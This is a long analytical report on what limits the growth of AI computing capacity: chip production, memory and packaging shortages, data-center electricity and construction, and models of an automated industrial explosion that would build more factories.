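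People disagree about how long AI chips last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because doing so would barely change the total. Owners tend to stop using chips for the most demanding work before the chips wear out. An analysis from March 2025 found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The chip may run other models for years afterwards, but an owner who is short of electricity has a reason to replace it early, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much per watt as its A100 from 2020.

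### Measuring the stock and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

The number of chips is harder to establish because companies seldom publish it. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides revenue by estimated prices for Nvidia and AMD. For Amazon, it starts with the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data center campuses, estimates that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, and arrives at a total of 2 to 3 million. In most of the database's 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The database's total leaves out smaller manufacturers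 and includes chips that have shipped but are not yet running.

Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), or doubling every seven months, is fitted to the amount sold each quarter since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Both rates are for new chips. Emberson's is higher mostly because it includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the lower rate is a better guide to current growth. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

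The stock of computing power can grow faster than production for a while after a boom. In 2025 the stock tripled, while newly installed computing power was only 2.7 times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the table above, the stock's growth slows from 3-fold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in 2027, although production grows at a steady 2.5-fold a year.

### Which input runs short

In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimated these shares by converting each company's chip sales and inventory into the wafers, packaging and memory they required, then dividing by estimates of world supply. Many of the inputs, such as yields and prices, are uncertain, but plausible errors are too small to explain the gap between 90 and 12 percent.

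The supply of logic wafers therefore did not limit AI chip production that year. TSMC could give AI designers more wafers by giving fewer to makers of phones and computers. Diverting all of those wafers to AI would have multiplied its supply about eightfold, or three doublings. At nine months per doubling, this reserve would last a little over two years, and longer if designers got more computing power out of each wafer.

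AI companies had no such reserve of high-bandwidth memory or packaging, because they already used nearly all of both. Some of the remaining memory was also in demand. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* could not attribute about 38 percent of the high-bandwidth memory supplied in the last quarter of 2024 to the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of US export controls.

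Memory companies have shifted some production from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix has shifted the most, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, by the think tank CSIS. But memory analyst Mike Howard noted in a talk abstract for SEMI, an industry association, that converting production lines takes years, as do getting new tools and building factories. The conversion also spreads the shortage to phones and computers.

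By September 2026, TSMC's advanced logic was also in short supply. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports shortages of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and CoWoS packaging capacity, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest shares. Newer AI chips such as the TPUv7 use the 3-nanometer generation, so they compete with the newest phones for capacity. 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) reports that smartphones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, against 68 percent for high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and other processors. Moving all the smartphone revenue into that category would enlarge it by less than a third. AI chips could still replace some of the ordinary processors in production, but most further growth will have to come from new capacity for logic, memory and packaging together.

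### Memory prices and new factories

Prices of some Samsung memory chips rose by as much as 60 percent in 2026, according to IndustryWeek's *Another Chip Shortage Is on the Horizon* (2026). TSMC was considering raising its CoWoS packaging prices by up to 20 percent in October, according to supply-chain sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter, or 80 percent of its revenue. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company has long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion the year before. Forty trillion won is less than half of its third-quarter operating profit, so a lack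 of cash is not limiting its expansion. The market research firm IDC (2026) says that the major producers are deliberately prioritizing profitability and advanced products over volume.

According to Wang's *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026), SK Hynix plans to spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three Korean sites over the coming decades, but even with the faster schedule it does not expect to meet projected demand for AI memory. It has also committed $38 billion to two new factories (TechSpot, *SK Hynix is spending $38 billion to build two new chip fabs*, 2026). Samsung is investing $34 billion in high-bandwidth memory. CSIS thinks SK Hynix's planned plants in the United States and South Korea are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027.

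Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by years. SK Hynix says it could last through 2030, and Samsung also expects it to last for years, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (2026). Both companies profit when customers believe this and sign long contracts. Investors seem less sure. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite record profits. Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) describes worries that record spending will lead to oversupply. Castellano expects the danger to come when the new factories start production, according to *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (2026). A glut would make copies cheaper to host at first, so more could run. Memory makers would then probably build fewer factories, which would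 slow growth some years later.

### How long rapid growth can last

Demand is the best reason to expect continued growth. Anthropic's spending on computing power is increasing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Stewart reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. TSMC says it checks customers' orders against their finances, data-center construction and the available electricity, and that demand still exceeds what it can make. It expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and plans to double its output of 2-nanometer chips in 2027.

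A shortage of money may limit expansion more than a shortage of orders. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings to keep expanding. TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its investment budget unchanged at $60 to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts' forecasts for its 2027 budget average about $75 billion, roughly a fifth more.

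Epoch AI has also argued that lengthening lead times will slow growth. AI developers once needed only to rent a modest number of chips, but further expansion requires new data centers and factories. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once and would rather pay for a tenfold step, then decide on the next after seeing the results. If each tenfold step takes three years instead of one, computing power grows only about 2.2-fold a year instead of tenfold.

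From the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity will have grown about ninefold, or 2.1-fold a year. Computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year over most of that period, so computing power per packaged wafer has grown about 1.2-fold a year. If that improvement continues and TSMC doubles its capacity again by the end of 2028, as planned, production of computing power will grow roughly 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months. Growth could be faster if Rubin raises the improvement per wafer, other packaging companies add capacity, or TSMC expands its plans again. But a slowdown from 2.5-fold growth still looks more likely than not, because the factories needed to prevent it would already have to be under construction.

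If spending on chips stayed flat, new production would still grow by about 30 percent a year, because chips become more cost-effective at that rate. A shortage can raise prices and offset some of this gain.

Slower growth in chip production would take time to show in the total stock. If production grew 1.7-fold a year, the stock would rise from the 40 million H100-equivalents in the table for 2026 to about 155 million at the end of 2028. If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach about 259 million. With the same computing power per copy, the larger stock would support about two-thirds more copies.

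## Electricity and data-center construction

A finished chip cannot run copies until it has a building, cooling and electricity. Providing these can take longer than making the chip.

### Watts per copy

Three numbers give the power that one running copy needs:

watts per copy = chip power × overhead ÷ copies per chip

Overhead is the power used by everything in the data center besides the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips alone, because it also contains ordinary processors and networking. Equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, raises the total by a factor of 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add a factor of 1.4 at peak load. Multiplying the three factors gives 2.44, so the AI chips use about 40 percent of the power.

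Nvidia's GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts, or 3.4 kilowatts with overhead. A rack of 72 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory. Kimi K3's parameters would fill 1.56 terabytes, leaving about 19.2 terabytes for the agents' caches. If each cache takes 25 gigabytes, as in Dean's example, the rack can run about 770 agents, or 10.7 per chip, with each agent using 320 watts. With texts ten times as long, each agent would need about 3.2 kilowatts.

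OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the power each agent needs. The company reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 480,000 H100-equivalents that ran OpenAI's models in October 2025 would have drawn about 520 megawatts while producing 220 million tokens per second, or 2.4 joules per token. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run averaged 41 tokens per second, so each would have needed about 100 watts. If the internal model used ten times as much energy per token, each agent would have needed about 1 kilowatt, and all 10,000 would have needed about 10 megawatts.

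A human brain runs on about 20 watts. OpenAI's 520 megawatts supported 116,000 brain-equivalents of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 4.5 kilowatts each. Much of the difference arises because these chips averaged only about an eighth of their peak speed. At full speed, a brain-equivalent would need about 0.55 kilowatts.

| Digital mind | Power | Multiple of a brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| One of OpenAI's 7 million digital workers, averaged over 24 hours | 75 W | 4 |
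| Frontier agent running around the clock | 100 W to 3.2 kW | 5 to 160 |
| Brain-equivalent at 10^15 FLOP/s | 4.5 kW | 225 |
| Brain emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s | 4.5 MW | 225,000 |

AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the power needed to run a brain-equivalent would fall to 20 watts in about 16 years. Better software could make it fall much faster. S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy used per prompt to its Gemini model 33-fold in one year. But agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, so the newest kinds of copies may need more power even as older kinds need less.

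### Current use and forecasts

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts before overhead. Epoch AI also estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts with overhead, roughly New York State's peak demand. This assumes that every chip runs at full power at once.

Actual consumption is lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, gives the IEA's 2030 figure as 465 terawatt-hours (TWh), which implies about 155 TWh in 2025, or an average of 18 gigawatts. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centers together will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025.

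Forecasts for the United States are higher than the IEA's global forecast would suggest. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. If both central forecasts were right, data centers in the rest of the world would use only about 300 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues start from forecasts of equipment shipments and do not model shortages of grid power, whereas the IEA thinks bottlenecks make faster growth less likely. The US forecast is therefore closer to what companies want to run, while the IEA's is closer to what they can connect to the grid. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extends recent trends and projects that US AI data centers alone will reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

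Grid operators have to plan for data-center demand without knowing how much of it will appear. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, expects this demand to grow by up to about 30 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030 (PJM, *Planning*). Growth could reach 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, the region would run short of electricity on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

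The requests in Texas are far larger. The total in Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026) is nearly 16 times the power needed for every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. Data centers made up almost 90 percent of the queue in June. Chipmakers could not fill that many data centers for years, so many of the requests must be speculative or duplicates. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator says the influx has made its demand forecasts wrong.

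### From empty land to a running data center

A developer needs land and permits, a grid connection or generators, transformers, a building, and finally servers. Much of this work can proceed in parallel, so the slowest step determines when copies can start running.

Construction is rarely the slowest step. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) reports that building a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, while the average wait for power is four years. S&P Global puts the wait for a grid connection in key markets at six years or more. According to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a new transmission line takes about a decade, and gas turbines are backlogged into the early 2030s.

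Transformers, which convert electricity between voltages, used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the building with interior work, racks and networking takes 150 days, from a finished roof to first operation.

The largest AI companies still build much faster than these waiting times suggest. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports build times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI follows. Their builders can choose places with spare power, order equipment early and pay for their own generators. Epoch AI also includes planned sites only once construction has started, which leaves out projects still waiting for a connection.

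The biggest operating site in November 2026 was the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus's computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts. Cooling and other losses bring the total to about 1.2 gigawatts, enough for nearly 4 million agents at 320 watts each.

The record power capacity for a single data-center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. If it sets the record then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 17 months. A site that hasn't yet broken ground could still overtake it, but would have to be built unusually fast.

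### Ways to get power sooner

Many developers plan to generate electricity on site with natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects in the US pipeline, but the IEA finds that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to power data centers by 2030.

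A data center that can't fall back on the grid needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it draws. A facility with a gigawatt of servers draws about 1.5 gigawatts in total, so it needs 1.9 to 2.5 gigawatts of generators. At an assumed $2.5 billion per gigawatt, the generators would cost $5 to 6 billion. That is expensive for backup and peak capacity, but the servers cost about $30 billion and lose roughly $6 billion of value each year if they last five years, so generators that let them start a year earlier could pay for themselves. Generators can also considerably worsen local air pollution. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines.

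Data centers use batteries to smooth the power draw of AI servers, which can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Most batteries run down within hours, so they can cover a short peak in demand but cannot replace a power plant.

Pausing copies during those peaks could free much more capacity. Grids need enough generators for their busiest hours and have power to spare the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could serve another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent at the right times, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. A company can pause agents doing research more easily than it can interrupt a customer's conversation, and it may be able to move some of those agents to another region. Very little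 output would be lost, but the equipment and contracts needed to do this at scale are still at an early stage.

Data centers could also use more of their existing connection capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of it on average, because they keep reserves for failures and maintenance. On that assumption, Smith and colleagues' 2030 forecast requires 148 gigawatts of connections, with 17.4 gigawatts added each year.

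### Local opposition

A community can block a data center even when the developer has the money and equipment to build it. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI and its partners are developing a site, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed another site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. In August 2026, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection, which delayed the first group of approvals. Developers that do not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026), *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

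Electricity bills are a large part of the dispute over data centers. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that wholesale power costs in PJM's region rose 46 percent, to $56.7 billion, in the part of 2026 it covers. Forecasts of demand can raise bills before any data center opens, because PJM buys generating capacity in advance. State consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor wanted PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). More demand does not always raise prices, because a large new customer on a grid with spare capacity can spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales.

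### Data centers in orbit

Data centers in orbit would avoid both grid connections and local opposition. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. No computing system in orbit yet compares with a large data center on the ground.

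Some orbits offer almost constant sunlight, but a one-gigawatt data center there would need about 3 square kilometers of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency. Cooling is harder than on Earth because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Radiators at 60°C can emit about 1.25 kilowatts per square meter, counting both sides, so a gigawatt needs at least 0.8 square kilometers of them. SpaceX has suggested that satellites could provide 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. At that ratio, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 launches of 100 tonnes each. Radiation also damages chips, repairs are difficult, and copies that work closely together need very fast links between satellites.

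Putting data centers in orbit would also not relieve the shortage of chips and memory. Electricity is only a small part of what a copy costs, so the main attraction of orbit is avoiding a long wait for power.

### Paying for construction

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The total capital cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

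The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts worldwide spending on data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, including some $670 billion by the largest US technology companies. Spending $1 trillion a year on AI data centers alone would pay for about 33 gigawatts annually. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's count, notes that the total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The total therefore can't be converted into 100 gigawatts of new data centers.

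The same spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments. The pace of construction therefore depends more on investors. If they begin to doubt that AI will earn enough, a project can lose its funding even when land, power and chips are available.

### Does electricity limit growth?

Electricity is a small part of hosting cost. If a gigawatt of servers lasts five years and the rest of the data center lasts 15, together they cost about $7 billion a year, excluding interest and staff. Running the facility at full power, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds about $1 billion. Doubling the electricity price would raise the hosting cost by about 13 percent. For an agent that draws 1 kilowatt, electricity costs 8 cents an hour, about 1 percent of the $7 customer price estimated for the Navier–Stokes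 agents.

Ostrovsky concludes that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably find a way to pay for power, since they can outbid most other users. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* argues instead that power is now the main constraint on AI progress. High bids can redirect electricity from existing plants, but they cannot quickly produce transformers or transmission lines. Higher prices do encourage manufacturers to expand, but that takes years. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 already faces delays or cancellation.

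New chips needed roughly 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in 2025, judging by OpenAI's additions that year. If efficiency improves 40 percent a year, chips made in 2028 will need about 0.36 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The chip forecasts in the previous section would then require about 26 gigawatts of new power in 2028 if production grows 1.7-fold a year from 2026, and 57 gigawatts if it grows 2.5-fold. World electricity use is growing by about 1,050 TWh a year, or 120 gigawatts on average, based on figures in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). AI would need about a fifth of that growth in the first case and nearly half in the second. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the second case would cost $1.7 trillion in 2028.

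Electricity is therefore unlikely to hold growth below the 1.7-fold yearly rate that chip packaging seems to allow, but it could well prevent a return to 2.5-fold. The IEA forecasts that electricity use will triple in five years, which is growth of about 25 percent a year. Combined with a 40 percent yearly gain in efficiency, this also implies 1.7-fold yearly growth in computing power. The forecast is only partly independent evidence for that rate, because the IEA also takes chip and memory shortages into account.

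If efficiency stopped improving, electricity would limit the population more firmly. All the electricity the world used in 2025 could run about 10 billion agents at 320 watts each, leaving none for other uses. Larger populations would need more efficient minds or far more electricity generation, and waste heat and available sunlight would ultimately limit their size.

For now, power most clearly affects where copies run. The United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts for AI by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average US generation capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Fortune (2025) quoted a post by a visitor to China's AI centers, who said people there consider energy a solved problem. China has the most room on its grid but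 less access to advanced chips, so it cannot simply fill that capacity with copies.

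## How fast factories could build more factories

Production of AI chips has been doubling about every nine months, while the world economy takes about two decades to double. This is possible because data centers still take only about 1 percent of world output. Spending on them could double at most six or seven times before it absorbed all of that output. Long before then, growth in computing power would come to depend on the mines, steelworks, power plants and machine-tool makers that supply chip factories. If chips and software also stop improving, the population of digital minds will eventually double only as fast as the whole industrial base.

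Industry grows slowly today partly because it needs people. A second factory is of little use without a second set of workers, and workers take about two decades to raise. If machines did all the work of making machines, including mining, construction and repair, a factory's output could go into more factories and the robots to staff them. Economists describe this case with the AK model, in which yearly output equals a constant A times the stock of capital K. If owners reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

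g = sA − d

With A at 0.5, s at 80 percent and d at 5 percent, g is 0.35 per year and capital doubles every two years. Growth does not slow down as capital accumulates, because the equation contains no fixed workforce.

### Three stages of automation

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect such an industry to develop in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It monitors each worker through a phone's camera and microphone, gives advice in real time, and plans production for whole firms. They estimate a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run organizations and another twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, for a total of about tenfold.

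Robots and other machines then replace the human workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole could reproduce even if no single robot could copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines do the building. Small things, such as bacteria, can usually be built faster than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial growth to start later and go more slowly than rapid improvement in AI. Developers have much less data on physical tasks than on office work, and even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, manufacturing millions of them would take years.

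### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could multiply at first, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI labor to control it. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The newsletter version, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, misprints both figures as billions.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. The calculation ignores the cost of human labor, roughly half the total, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. Better control by AI could cut the time by another factor of two to four, to a year or less.

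Dividing capital by output leaves out two effects that nearly cancel. New factories would add to output before the two years ended, which would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months. If 10 percent of the capital also wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 22 months. A more serious problem is that much of manufacturing produces food, medicine and other consumer goods, and a food plant cannot switch to making lathes.

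Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too fast. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which may be spread over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factory cost per robot would be about ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. These problems become minor once the doubling time reaches about two years, so they raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to a year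 or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may account for half the cost of a robot. They put less weight on this method, which also values the robot's work at today's wages, even though millions of robots would probably push those wages down.

The note's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Over a decade, the stock of robots would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year, but only tenfold if it doubled every three years.

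### Estimates from the whole supply chain

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar answer with much more detailed data. The US government's input-output tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one uses. Damon Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses them to find the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. Output must then satisfy

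x = Mx + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. M gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it must have. The rate g that solves the equation is called the Von Neumann growth rate. Suppose an economy has only one good, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of capital. The remaining 45 cents goes into new capital, so g is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 per year, and the economy doubles in 14 months.

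The table gives Binder's results as doubling times, with each row adding a cost to the ones above it. He expects the doubling time of a real robot economy to fall between the values in the two columns.

| Assumption added | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Industry pays for robots and computing power | 11 months | 7 months |
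| Mining and fuel cost more | 12 months | 7 months |
| Building and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots and computing power add little to the doubling time because they are a small part of the capital that industry needs. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to match the computation of a human brain. Even if robots and computing power each cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years with plants running the hours they do today.

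These results lend only limited support to the capital-to-output estimate, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest that method, and both calculations rely on US data and assume full automation. Binder's calculation is better, since it includes the mines and power plants that manufacturers depend on. It also casts doubt on the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers. With free labor, running every plant around the clock raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38 per year, which implies that the same machines produce only a little more than twice as much, and that a tenfold gain would require far more machines.

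The table also describes an economy already organized for growth. Construction and machinery make up 37 percent of its output, compared with about 6 percent of US output today. Reorganizing the real economy would take several years. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Most of these doubling times are longer than AI chip production's recent doubling time of nine months. At first, automated industry would do more to sustain hardware growth after AI had taken as large a share of the economy as it could than to speed that growth up. A faster population explosion would require the doublings to speed up.

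### How the doublings could speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as industry makes more of them. If a robot takes half as many resources to build, the same industry can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Based on how costs have fallen in related sectors, they estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. For the economy as a whole, they estimate three doublings.

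Suppose the stock of factories takes a year to double at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. After five and a quarter years, the stock is 512 times its original size, and the next doubling takes six and a half weeks. With a constant doubling time of one year, the stock would have grown only 38-fold.

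| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time until the stock doubles every 6.5 weeks | Growth in the stock by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 8-fold |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 512-fold |
| 5 | 8.75 years | 32,768-fold |

If the first doubling took two years instead of one, the stock in the middle case would take 10.5 years to grow 512-fold, instead of 5.25. The rule cannot hold forever, because in the middle case, with a first doubling of one year, the stock would become infinite after six years.

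In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate a maximum speed. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rat populations can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit for robots. A reader on LessWrong objects that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. That is true, but rats also have an advantage over factories, because they eat ready-made food, whereas factories need metal from ore and chips from purified silicon. The comparison shows that complex things can double in weeks, but it is weak evidence that an industrial economy could.

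Davidson and Hadshar also calculate that learning could cut the doubling time to hours before robots ran short of energy on Earth. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and assume a limit of 10^14, which leaves room for 30 doublings. But the power plants, mines and factories that robots depend on start from a much larger base. At the limit, the robots would use 10^16 watts, about 500 times what humanity uses now, so the energy supply could double only nine times. If the growth rate doubled after every three of those doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to six or seven weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital might improve more slowly than robots and slow their growth.

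### Lunar factories and monthly doubling

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would copy itself (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). A 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon and build a copy of itself from local materials within a year. If every factory built one copy a year, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years.

A factory like this must be able to make every part it contains, down to the screws and washers. Suppose it could make everything except one ton of chips per copy. The tenth round of copying would need 512 tons of chips from Earth, and the twentieth would need more than 500,000. Eventually, the number of factories could grow only as fast as chip deliveries allowed.

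A workshop group's scenario in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) was even faster. A 37-ton lunar installation would copy its main parts in 90 days, using a chemical plant that could process 40 times its own mass per year. But the plant's main products in those 90 days would include only 23 tons of metal and silicon, so the installation could not copy all of itself.

Robin Hanson suggests that an economy of ems might double every month. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he bases a similar figure partly on history. He estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so farming sped up growth 250-fold and industry sped it up about another 67-fold. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expects this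 phase to last only a year or so before something else changes.

He also argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that economic growth is limited because the number of workers grows far more slowly. Machines that could replace nearly all workers would remove this limit, and the economy would then follow the AK model.

The historical argument relies on two jumps in human growth, so it shows only that a large speedup has precedents. Hanson's factory doubling times are also much shorter than Binder's, possibly because a factory that buys steel, electricity and parts from other industries can make goods worth as much as its own equipment within months. Those industries have to expand too, and power plants take much longer to pay for themselves than machine tools. Monthly doubling would probably require much better technology as well as full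 automation.

### The slowest essential input

In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggests that advanced semiconductors could be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital industry needs, and that companies can make up for long construction times by expanding the sector. He also acknowledges that his data combine chips with other products, which may obscure the bottleneck. A chip shortage would matter more for digital minds than for the rest of industry. Even if steel mills doubled every year, the population of minds would grow more slowly if production of computing power doubled only every 16 months.

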